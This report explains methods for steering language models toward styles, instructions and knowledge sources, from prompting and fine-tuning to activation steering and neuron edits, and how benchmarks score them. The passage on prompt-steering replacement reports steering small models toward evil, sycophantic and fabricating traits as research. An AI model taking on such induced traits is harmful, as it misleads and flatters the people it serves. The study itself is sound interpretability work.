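# Steering language models: parametric and non-parametric methods for controlling style, instructions and knowledge

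## What does it mean to steer a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of writing, then tune them to answer questions and carry out requests. Most requests don't specify how long or formal the answer should be, or what information it may rely on. Steering a model means making its output meet a chosen constraint while the model still does its task. A model that replied to every question with the same formal sentence would meet a constraint on formality but fail to answer the questions.

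Suppose a teacher asks a language model to explain photosynthesis. The teacher might want a formal tone, which is a constraint on style, or exactly three bullet points, which is an explicit instruction. The teacher might also impose a constraint on knowledge by pasting in a textbook page and asking for an explanation that uses only that page and nothing the model learned in training. The task is the same in each case, and one answer could meet all three constraints.

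Style, instructions and knowledge differ in how easily anyone can tell whether the model has complied. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes style as how a model writes, not what it writes about, and gives reading level, politeness and toxicity as examples. Style comes in degrees, and two readers may disagree about a borderline case. Compliance with explicit instructions can be much clearer. For example, the IFEval test set includes a request for an email of at least 500 words that contains two given keywords and no commas, and a short program can check all of these requirements.

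Knowledge is a harder case than style or instructions because a sentence alone doesn't show where the model got it. "Chlorophyll absorbs light," for example, may appear both in the textbook page the model is given and in its training data. We can identify the source only when the two differ, for instance when the page lacks the answer or contradicts what the model learned. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, tests steering on 80 examples, 40 in which the model should refuse to answer and 40 in which it should flag a conflict.

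A request for a style becomes more like an instruction as it gets more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that states its goals at three levels of detail. For example, the loosest version of one goal is to write more redundantly. The next version requires the model to restate a point in other words immediately, and the strictest requires the answer to contain the characters "(i.e.,", which a program can check for.

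### The general form

Write *M* for the model and *x* for the input, so that *M*(*x*) is the ordinary, unsteered output. Let *g* be the goal, here a formal tone. In SteerEval, Xu and colleagues write the steered output as

*I*<sub>g</sub>(*M*, *x*)

where *I*<sub>g</sub> is an intervention that someone has built for the goal *g*. It has both the model and the input to work with, and it should return an output that expresses *g* and still answers *x*. The simplest intervention puts a sentence such as "Write in a formal, academic tone" in front of the request and leaves everything else alone. Others leave the request as it is and change something in the model. To see what there is to change, one needs a rough picture of the inside.

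### The parts of a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google used in many steering experiments, have 26 and 42 layers. Each layer takes each token's vector as input, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately.

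Much of the arithmetic in both blocks has the same shape. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write it as

*h*<sub>next</sub> = *W h* + *b*

where *h* is the incoming vector, *W* is a grid of numbers that multiplies it, and *b* is a vector of constants. *W* and *b* are weights. Training sets them, and after that they are the same for every text the model processes. The vectors *h* and *h*<sub>next</sub> are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. So a change to the weights stays until someone undoes it, whereas a change to an activation affects only the run in which it happens.

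The feed-forward block applies this formula twice, with a bend in the middle:

1. Multiply the incoming vector by one set of weights, usually to get a longer vector.
2. Apply a simple non-linear function to every number in that longer vector.
3. Multiply the result by a second set of weights, to get back to the original length, and add it to the residual stream.

Each number in the longer vector after step 2 is a neuron. The weights in step 3 determine what each neuron contributes when it is active. Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution from the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

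After the last layer the model produces one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*(*v*) is the score of token *v*, then

*P*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)) / sum of exp(*z*(*u*)) over all tokens *u*

Suppose the text so far is "Plants turn sunlight into" and there are only three candidates: "food" with a score of 2, "chemical" with 1 and "sugar" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Because a formal paragraph is built one token at a time, a small shift in the probabilities at every step can change the whole text.

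### Two uses of the word

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, distinguishes four places where someone could intervene. The table shows each in the notation above and applies it to the teacher's request.

| Place | In symbols | A way to get a formal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | *M*(*x*′) | Add a sentence to the prompt that asks for a formal tone |
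| Structure | *M*′(*x*) | Train the model further on formal answers, so that its weights change |
| State | *M*<sup>h</sup>(*x*) | Add a "formality" vector to the activations while the model runs |
| Output | *d*(*M*)(*x*) | Raise the scores of formal words before the program picks a token |

Miehling and colleagues use "steering" broadly, to cover all four. They define it as "any lightweight, deliberate control" of a model's behavior, though "lightweight" doesn't fit some kinds of further training well, because they can take a lot of computing. An and colleagues also count training as steering, alongside prompts, activation changes and score changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a similarly broad way. The 23 methods it compares include two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained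 model.

In the narrow sense, only the third row is steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for changes to activations at run time, as distinct from prompting and fine-tuning. It compares the model's behavior to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. The paper calls the whole family "adaptation", which it defines as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behavior to meet new requirements. This is close to what others mean by steering in the broad sense, so most of the disagreement is about labels.

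SteerEval uses an intermediate definition of steering that includes prompts and activation changes but excludes fine-tuning. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an influential benchmark, uses the word both broadly and narrowly. Its abstract ranks prompting first and fine-tuning second "for steering", but its results section calls the same methods "non-steering baselines". A reader could conclude from the same numbers either that prompting is the best way to steer or that prompting beats steering.

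In this report, "steering" covers any means of controlling a model's output, including prompting, and "activation steering" means changing the model's activations directly. There is a case for reserving "steering" for the narrow sense, because a multiplier sets the strength of an activation change and an ordinary prompt has no such control. But the boundary is not firm, since prompting also changes activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats it as a form of activation steering because the added words alter the activations of later tokens, strongly for some and hardly at all for others. The teacher who wants a formal explanation also doesn't care which part of the model changes. The practical question is which method gets the result most efficiently, and one word for all the methods makes that easier to ask. The usual split between parametric and non-parametric methods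 is a separate distinction, based on whether a method changes the weights.

### How success is scored

Since steering has two halves, the constraint and the task, a score for it has to cover both. The scheme that later benchmarks have largely copied comes from Wu and colleagues. Their targets are "concepts", such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model has to work into its answer to an unrelated request. A second language model acts as judge and gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2:

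- a target score (they call it the concept score) for how well the answer expresses the goal
- an instruction score for how well it relates to the original request
- a fluency score for how well it reads

The judge is meant to give each score independently of the other two. Yang and colleagues, who reuse this scheme, tell the judge to ignore grammar and coherence when looking for the concept, and to ignore relevance when rating fluency. Gibberish can therefore get full marks for the concept, so the concept score means little by itself.

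The benchmark combines the three marks with a harmonic mean. If *C*, *I* and *F* are the target, instruction and fluency scores, the overall score is

3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Unlike an ordinary average, a harmonic mean stays close to the lowest mark.

Suppose a steered model explains photosynthesis like this: "Photosynthesis constitute the process whereby the plant, it having absorbed of light, do produce thereof the glucose." The answer is on topic and clearly in the target style, but the grammar is very poor. SteerEval uses a scale from 0 to 4, which allows finer distinctions in such cases than a scale from 0 to 2. A judge might give this answer 4 for the target style, 4 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the harmonic mean would be 3 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 2. The table compares it with other hypothetical answers.

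| Answer | Target | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very formal, broken grammar | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Fairly formal, decent throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Very formal, unreadable | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Well written, not formal at all | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 0 |

An ordinary average gives the first two answers the same score, though most people would much prefer the second. The penalty matters because the usual way to get more of a trait is to steer more strongly, which damages other qualities of the answer. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of activation steering in SteerEval, the target score tended to rise, but past a certain point the instruction and fluency scores fell. The harmonic mean peaked at moderate strengths.

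Yang and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each answer and then average over answers, so readers cannot calculate the overall score from the three average marks. For one group of style goals in SteerEval, the unsteered Gemma-2-9B averages 1.16 for the target, 3.94 for the instruction and 3.70 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 2.16, but the benchmark reports 1.38, presumably because many answers scored zero on the target and therefore zero overall. These figures also show that a model can express a trait a little without steering, so the fair measure of a method is its gain over the unsteered model.

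To check the judge, Wu and colleagues had five people each mark 30 steered answers. The judge's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.58, and the human marks correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is not all that well. That seems good enough for averages over thousands of answers but rather weak for judging any single one.

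*Why Steering Works*, by Xu and colleagues, measures the effect of steering without a judge. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to two prewritten answers to the same request, one with the trait and one with its opposite, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review. The log of the ratio between these probabilities measures preference, the model's lean toward the trait, and their sum measures utility, its ability to produce a proper review of either kind. If, to use unrealistically large numbers, steering moves the glowing review from 3 to 0.09 percent and the damning one from 1 to 0.01 percent, the ratio rises from 3 to 9 but the sum falls from 4 to 0.1 percent. The model then favors praise more strongly but is much less likely to write either review. Because utility measured this way counts every other good review as a failure, it is better for comparing steering strengths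 on the same pair than as an absolute score.

The three-part score also misses some failures, as the photosynthesis request shows. The judge's instruction score measures only whether the answer is on topic, so an explanation with the wrong number of bullet points could still get full marks on it. Counting bullets requires a separate check, like those in IFEval. None of the three scores measures truth, so a fluent, formal explanation could score a perfect 2 even if its facts were wrong. They also don't measure whether the facts came from the textbook page, so work on knowledge constraints needs tests with known correct answers.

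Steering can also affect behavior that the judged answer doesn't show. A model steered toward formality might explain photosynthesis very well but have become worse at arithmetic, which would only show up on an arithmetic test. Yang and colleagues add nine further measures of side effects, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests.

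## What makes a method parametric or non-parametric?

A simple way to sort steering methods is by whether they change the model or only its input. Fine-tuning, such as training a model further on a thousand formal explanations, is parametric because it changes the model's parameters, also called weights. Switching off some of the model's neurons is also parametric. Prompting is non-parametric because an instruction such as "Write in a formal, academic tone" leaves the weights unchanged.

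The division between parametric and non-parametric methods is convenient but not a settled standard. None of the taxonomies compared at the end of this section uses it, though several authors come close. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) names "weight-based or prompt-based steering" as the usual options and offers activation steering as an alternative to both. *Why Steering Works* (Xu et al.) labels LoRA and other weight updates "parametric interventions" in a figure caption, but doesn't contrast them with anything called non-parametric. Educative, a site that teaches programming, uses "non-parametric fine-tuning" to mean putting task data in the prompt, though nothing is tuned.

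### Where the words come from

The terms "parametric" and "non-parametric" come from statistics, where a parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable values, however much data one collects. For example, a statistician can describe the heights of a thousand adults with a bell curve using only the mean and the standard deviation, and can discard the measurements after computing them. A non-parametric model has no fixed size. The k-nearest-neighbors method, for instance, predicts a new case by looking up the most similar old ones, so it has to keep the data and grows as more comes in. In this strict sense, every ordinary language model is parametric, whatever prompt it receives.

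*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) applied the terms "parametric" and "non-parametric" to two kinds of memory. Its system searches Wikipedia for passages relevant to a question, then writes an answer with those passages as input. The parametric memory is the weights of BART, the 400-million-parameter network that writes the answer. The non-parametric memory is a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Like a non-parametric model in statistics, the index grows as data is added. The team showed that swapping in a different index updates the system's knowledge without retraining.

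The term "non-parametric" applies more loosely to steering than to memory. Prompts presumably came to share the label because the system joins each retrieved passage to the question, so the passage reaches the model in the same way as a prompt. But a one-line request for a formal tone is hardly a store of data, and its only similarity to the Wikipedia index is that both are outside the weights.

Lewis and colleagues also use the term "parametric knowledge" for facts that the model can recall from its weights. For example, BART could complete "The Sun" to "The Sun Also Rises" without any documents, so the title must have been in its weights. On one set of questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the full system was still right 11.8 percent of the time.

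"Stored knowledge" is a less confusing name for parametric knowledge, because both parametric and non-parametric methods can affect whether a model uses it. A teacher who writes "Ignore the textbook page and answer from memory" in a prompt is using a non-parametric method to make the model use its parametric knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model to rely on documents over its stored knowledge is using a parametric method to make the model use information from outside its parameters.

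*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-parametric" in yet another sense. It applies the word to tools such as web search, because the model learns from the prompt which tools it has. The paper controls the use of those tools with a steering vector. On math problems, the vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's average from 1.93 tool calls per problem to 0.35, while accuracy fell from 51.0 to 48.3 percent. "Non-parametric" here describes the tools, not the steering method. Even in that sense the label is debatable, since a model trained on web text presumably has some stored idea of what a search is.

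Knowledge can also move from retrieved text into trained weights. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), the teacher is a model that reads retrieved evidence. The same model, without the evidence, learns to match the teacher's predictions with the help of a separate trained module, which the paper calls a parametric memory.

### Why switching off a neuron counts as a weight change

Switching off a neuron can be called parametric because editing the weights would have exactly the same effect. It involves no training, however, and the stored weights can stay unchanged while a program sets the neuron to zero in each run. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024) presents switching off neurons as a way to get a model to rewrite formal text informally.

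The feed-forward block ends by multiplying the neurons' activations *h* by a grid of weights *W*, called the down-projection matrix. Each neuron has its own column in *W*, and the output is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

Take a tiny block with three neurons and two outputs. The rows of *W* are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), so its columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). If the activations are (2, 1, 3), the output is

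2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (2, −1) = (8, −2)

Now switch off neuron 3, so that its activation is 0 and not 3:

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (2, −1) = (2, 1)

Alternatively, leave the neuron on and replace its column with zeros:

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (0, 0) = (2, 1)

The output is the same, and would be for any other activations, because neuron 3 can affect the output only through its column.

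The same goes for turning a neuron up or down. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, give each neuron a coefficient *α*, where 1 leaves it alone, 0.5 halves it and 0 would switch it off. They then build the coefficients into the weights:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* diag(*α*)

Here diag(*α*) is a matrix with the coefficients on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it scales each column of *W* by that neuron's coefficient. Wu, Xie and colleagues call this step weight folding. A formula gives the coefficients without repeated rounds of training, and the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs. They describe their method as activation steering, which is also correct, because they design a change to the activations and then apply it by editing the weights.

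A method can be defined as parametric if it changes the model's weights, or if some fixed change to those weights would produce the same output for every text. Otherwise it is non-parametric. This definition classifies fine-tuning, neuron deactivation and ordinary prompts as expected, but steering vectors are harder to classify.

### The hard case of steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's activations as it runs. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues write a steered layer as

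*h*<sub>next</sub> = *W h* + *b* + *m v*

where *v* is the vector and *m* is the steering strength. Since *b* and *m v* are both constants, we can add them together first:

*h*<sub>next</sub> = *W h* + (*b* + *m v*)

That is an ordinary layer with a different bias, and the bias is one of the model's weights. If the layer has no bias, we can treat it as having a bias of zero. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation and concludes that the line between changing activations and changing weights "can be blurry".

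Adding a steering vector and switching off a neuron are different sorts of edit, even though they can produce the same output. In the tiny block, adding the vector (−6, 3) to the original output gives (8, −2) + (−6, 3) = (2, 1), the same result as switching off neuron 3. The two results match only for that one set of activations. The table shows the results on other texts, where neuron 3 is less active.

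| Activations | No edit | Neuron 3 off | Vector (−6, 3) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (8, −2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (−3, 3.5) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−4, 4) |

Neuron 3 adds its activation times (2, −1) to the output. In the first row that is (6, −3), which the vector happens to cancel. In the second row the neuron adds only (1, −0.5), but the vector still subtracts (6, −3), so it overshoots by (−5, 2.5). In the last row the neuron's activation is already zero, so switching it off changes nothing, but the vector still subtracts (6, −3).

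Switching off a neuron corresponds to changing *W*, and its effect depends on how active the neuron is, while adding a vector corresponds to changing *b* and has the same immediate effect on every text. A steering vector also sets only two numbers, whereas a full update to the tiny block would set eight, six in the matrix and two in the bias.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) tests both kinds of edit on feed-forward neurons. One version multiplies 20 selected neurons in each layer by 1.5, 2 or 2.5, which is equivalent to scaling 20 columns of *W*. The other adds a style vector to the activations of all the neurons in a layer, which is still a bias change even though it happens one step before the output. In the three-neuron example, adding (0, 0, −3) always shifts the output by (−6, 3), because the third column of *W* is (2, −1) and −3 × (2, −1) = (−6, 3).

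The bias argument only works if the program adds the same vector at every token of every text, and many methods don't. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the EasySteer toolkit, define steering as a change to an activation when some condition is met, such as a certain word, a position in the text or a stage of processing. Chen and colleagues add their vector only where the model is about to write a heading that could start a tool call. Heyman and Vandeputte compute a separate strength for each token from the activations, and *MetaSteer* (2026) learns a change that varies with the context. No single bias can reproduce any of these methods, because a bias is the same at every token.

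It seems better to define "parametric" using only the weights the model already has, including biases. An engineer could build a condition into the network by adding a small component, with its own weights, that detects headings and switches the vector on. But if added components counted, almost anything a program does to a model would be parametric, and the word would stop being useful.

Applied strictly, then, the definition classifies some activation steering as parametric and some as non-parametric. A formality vector is parametric if the program adds it at every token, but non-parametric if the program skips the tokens of the user's question. This distinction is not very helpful, because these are two settings of the same tool.

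#### Is a steering vector a prompt in disguise?

If a steering vector is hard to group with weights, perhaps it should be grouped with prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte count prompting as a form of activation steering, but that doesn't mean every activation change corresponds to some prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching any activation a prompt could produce, provided that the model's weights and the steering vector come from continuous random distributions. Intuitively, prompts consist of whole tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a random shift from one of these points has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. The paper extends the result to vectors computed in a standard way from example texts.

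The theorem shows that steering vectors can produce internal states that no prompt can produce exactly. It doesn't show that these states lead to text that no prompt can elicit, because a prompt might produce activations close enough to the steered ones that the model writes the same answer.

#### Does the distinction predict anything?

Even if the line between parametric and non-parametric methods is blurry, it might still be useful if methods on either side behaved differently. *Why Steering Works* tested this by applying a multiplier to weight updates, LoRA and vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, another small open model, and found curves of much the same shape for all three. Preference for the target trait grew roughly in a straight line at small multipliers, then leveled off. The models' ability to write a sensible answer, with or without the trait, was highest near zero and fell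 as the multiplier moved away from it in either direction.

That is decent evidence that changing the bias and changing the matrix are less different than their labels imply. But the direct weight updates changed only the down-projection, and the similarity may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer at once.

### Three tests and where they disagree

The definition above classifies methods by what they alter, but people also use the labels as shorthand for whether a change persists and whether it requires training. Full fine-tuning is parametric by all three criteria because it uses training to make a lasting change to the weights. A typed prompt meets none of the criteria, and the methods in between meet some but not others.

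Here, a change "persists" if someone who copied the model's weights would also get the change. How long it lasts is a worse test, because almost any change lasts as long as someone leaves it on. For example, a company can put the same system prompt in front of every conversation for a year, but a copy of the weights would not include that prompt.

| Method | What it alters | Does a copy of the weights include it? | Does it need training? | Class by the definition |
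|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Input text | No | No | Non-parametric |
| Retrieval | Input text | No | Not of the model, though the search component usually does | Non-parametric |
| Soft prompt | Vectors placed before the input | No | Yes | Non-parametric |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | Yes | Yes | Parametric |
| LoRA | Weights, through a small added matrix | Only if merged in | Yes | Parametric |
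| Neuron deactivation | Activations, or equally columns of weights | Only if folded in | No | Parametric |
| Steering vector at every token | Activations, or equally a bias | Only if written into the bias | Sometimes | Parametric |
| Steering vector under a condition | Activations | No | Sometimes | Non-parametric |
| Token-score change that depends on context | Scores of possible next tokens | No | Sometimes | Non-parametric |

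**Soft prompts** are the hardest to classify. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that goes where the vectors for the first few words would normally go. Training sets their values, so they needn't correspond to real words. The model's weights stay frozen, which makes the method non-parametric by the definition. But Ostermann and colleagues group soft prompts with LoRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and An and colleagues count prefix tuning, a close relative, as training-based. Their view is reasonable because the trained vectors stay the same for every text, as weights do. It makes sense to treat a soft prompt as fine-tuning when estimating data and computing time, and as a prompt when the model must stay untouched.

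**Retrieval** is non-parametric as long as the model's weights are left unchanged. The original system of Lewis and colleagues was a mixture of both, because they also trained BART and the question encoder while keeping the Wikipedia index fixed.

LoRA fails the persistence test while its added matrix is in a separate file, since anyone can detach the matrix and get the original model back. LoRA is still parametric because the original matrix plus the addition is another matrix of weights, and merging the two doesn't change what the model computes.

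**Token-score changes** raise the same problem as steering vectors. Raising the score of "therefore" by the same amount at every step would be equivalent to adding a bias to the model's final scores. An and colleagues raise scores only among the tokens that already have a high probability at each step. Those tokens change from step to step, so no fixed bias has the same effect. The trained memory in *From Lookups to Lessons*, which adds a correction to the token scores, is even harder to classify because it has its own weights but leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

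Whether a method needs training is the least reliable of the three guides to whether it is parametric. Neuron deactivation is equivalent to a weight change but needs no training, and a soft prompt has to be trained even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Activation steering can be done with or without training. In EasySteer, Xu and colleagues distinguish "analysis-based" steering, which computes a vector from the activations on example texts, from "learning-based" steering, which trains the change on a task. The model's weights stay frozen in both.

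Persistence depends mostly on how someone deploys the method. A run-time vector can apply to one user's request and not to the next, whereas a change written into the weights affects everyone who uses that copy. The run-time version usually slows the model somewhat. In the EasySteer tests, steering every layer of a small model reduced its speed on short answers by 12.3 percent, from about 10,250 to 8,990 tokens per second. Writing the vector into an existing bias would avoid this slowdown, but then nobody could turn it off for a single request.

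What a method alters is therefore the best of the three tests, even though it gives a strange answer for steering vectors.

### Other ways to sort the methods

Ostermann and colleagues avoid the problem by using three groups, for methods that change inputs, weights or activations. Steering vectors belong to the activ
group whether or not the program adds them at every token. They also compare methods by reversibility, and say that fine-tuning is hard to reverse while techniques that leave the model intact are easy to reverse. Fine-tuning is hard to reverse if the original weights are gone or if someone wants to undo only part of the training, but anyone with a backup can restore the old model by loading a file.

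The grouping by Ostermann and colleagues also has gaps. It puts soft prompts with the weight methods, although they change no weights. Neuron deactivation has no obvious place in it, because they describe steering as adding something to the activations, and switching off a neuron multiplies its activation by zero.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark instead separates methods that work directly on the model's internal representations from those that don't. It groups prompting and fine-tuning together as "non-representation-based" methods, although the parametric split separates them. This grouping suits their aim of finding out whether activation steering beats the older alternatives, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding between a prompt and a fine-tuned model.

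The survey by Wehner and colleagues groups methods by how people design them. It covers more than 130 papers on representation engineering, which means finding how a model represents a concept internally and using that to control its behavior. In one of its examples, a vector for honesty is computed from the difference between the model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie. That vector can then guide the training of a LoRA module. One could also add the same vector directly to the activations. Both methods count as representation engineering, although the first trains new weights and the second can leave the model's weights unchanged. The survey excludes soft prompts and changes to token scores.

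Sorting by place of intervention, as Miehling and colleagues do with input, structure, state and output, is the most complete of these schemes because it includes methods that change token scores. Their structural category includes changes to the architecture as well as the weights, so it can also cover newly added components. *MetaSteer* argues that location alone doesn't distinguish activation methods well enough, because they also differ in the shape they assume a concept has inside the model and in how they learn the change. The blog post *On representation steering* (2025) divides them further for a similar reason, separating steering vectors from representation finetuning, which trains changes to chosen activations.

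For most purposes, "parametric" can refer to fine-tuning and neuron edits, and "non-parametric" to prompts and retrieval, with changes to activations and token scores as a third group of run-time methods. Neuron deactivation could also go in the third group, since programs often carry it out at run time. The case for grouping it with fine-tuning is that it affects the model exactly as deleting some weights would, so it raises the same question of what else those weights did.

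## How does a prompt steer a model, and when does it fail?

A prompt steers a model by adding text to its input, so that every token of the answer depends on the added text as well as on the request. Anyone who can type to a model can do this and can quickly change or remove the instruction, so prompting is usually the first method people try.

### The forms of a prompt

The table shows four ways for the teacher to get a formal explanation of photosynthesis.

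| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | "Explain photosynthesis. Write in a formal, academic tone." |
| System prompt | Before the conversation starts: "You write for a university audience. Use full sentences and technical terms. Avoid contractions, slang and jokes, even if the user writes casually." Later, from the user: "Explain photosynthesis." |
| Worked examples | The question "Why is the sky blue?" with the answer "Atmospheric gases scatter short wavelengths of light more strongly than long ones," then one or two similar pairs, then "Explain photosynthesis." |
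| Prompt written by another model | Whatever a second model returns when the teacher asks it for instructions that produce formal answers, then "Explain photosynthesis." |

System prompts tend to be longer than plain instructions because they have to cover requests the developer hasn't seen yet. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), the prompt for concise answers sets a limit of 50 words and tells the model never to apologize for brevity. The poetic prompt asks for Shakespeare's English and includes four lines of sample verse. With system prompts for eight styles, GPT-4 judged that 99 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers had the intended style, though the test was lenient because it was told to answer "no" only if the style was clearly missing. When a system prompt asked for a mixture of styles, the figure fell to 75 percent.

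Worked examples can convey a constraint that is easier to show than to describe, such as a particular teacher's style. But the model may also copy unintended features of the examples. If every sample answer is one sentence long, the model's explanation of photosynthesis may be too. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that found that the choice and order of examples also affect the output.

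A model-written prompt can take any of these forms. The second model can also write several candidates, so that a program can test them and keep the best.

### What a prompt changes inside the model

The words of a prompt influence the answer through the attention blocks. Heyman and Vandeputte measure this influence by subtraction:

1. Give the model a request with a steering instruction, and save its answer.
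2. Run the model over the request, the instruction and that answer, and record the activations at each token of the answer.
3. Run it over the request and the same answer without the instruction, and record the activations again.
4. Subtract the second set from the first.

This gives one vector per token, which is what the instruction added at that point. The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference can only come from the instruction.

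The additions vary greatly in size from token to token. When Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, was prompted to flatter the user, they were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could go either way, and very small on many other tokens. This makes intuitive sense, because the word after "I think your plan is" determines whether the answer flatters, while the word after "the Eiffel" is almost fixed.

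An ordinary steering vector ignores this pattern and pushes equally hard on every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) model, sets the push for each token separately:

*h*<sub>steered</sub> = *h* + *m* *λ*(*h*) *v*, where *λ*(*h*) = max(0, *w* · *h* + *c*)

As before, *h* is the activation, *v* is the steering vector and *m* is the overall strength. The new term *λ* is a small detector that estimates from the activation how much steering each token should get. If *w* · *h* + *c* is 2.5 at the start of a sentence and −0.8 in the middle of a name, the first token gets 2.5 *m v* and the second gets no steering. Training sets *v*, *w* and *c*.

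The training data consists of answers where prompting worked. For each personality trait, an automated pipeline wrote 20 questions and five instructions that elicit the trait, and the model answered each combination ten times. A judge then removed any of these 1,000 answers that were incoherent or lacked the trait. The PSR model learned to bring the unprompted activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

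Heyman and Vandeputte tested the result on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Because stronger steering makes answers less coherent, they compared the methods by setting each to the strength where its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
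| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

PSR applied at every layer beat the prompt it was imitating on all three models. Varying the steering strength by token clearly helps when steering acts on one layer. It matters much less when steering acts on every layer, and in that setting constant vectors did better on Llama-3.2-3B. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to later layers shifting a constant push toward the tokens that need it. So prompting does affect some tokens more than others, but a method can get the same effect without copying that variation.

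Explicit instructions were harder to imitate than traits. On format instructions from IFEval, the PSR version that did best on most models came within four points of prompting on three of the four models, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 71.9 percent against prompting's 85.7. This is partly because five of the twelve instruction types include a detail such as the number of sections. A single vector can push the model to use sections but can't also specify how many. Without those five types, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. It also scored slightly higher than prompting on AXBENCH's concepts, with 1.120 out of 2 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B.

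We can describe any prompt as a change to a model's activations by subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it. The change is sometimes simple enough that one direction and a small detector can reproduce it. This seems to be true of personality traits, but only partly true of exact instructions.

### How well do models follow explicit instructions?

IFEval contains 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable constraints. Such benchmarks usually report two scores, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) calls prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. Suppose the teacher asks for three bullet points, at most 100 words and the word "chlorophyll," and the model's answer meets the word limit and includes "chlorophyll" but has four bullet points. The instruction-level score is two out of three, and the prompt-level score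 is zero because one constraint failed.

A high IFEval score can partly reflect practice on the same kinds of constraint. IFBench, a set of 300 prompts from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), therefore uses 58 other types, and its results show that most models overfit to a small set of familiar constraints. FollowBench uses another model to judge constraints that code can't check, such as style, but judges can be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model passed 65.7 percent of the answers, while a program passed only 21.3 percent.

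#### What happens as instructions accumulate

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concerned the essay's structure, such as its number of paragraphs and exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
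|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
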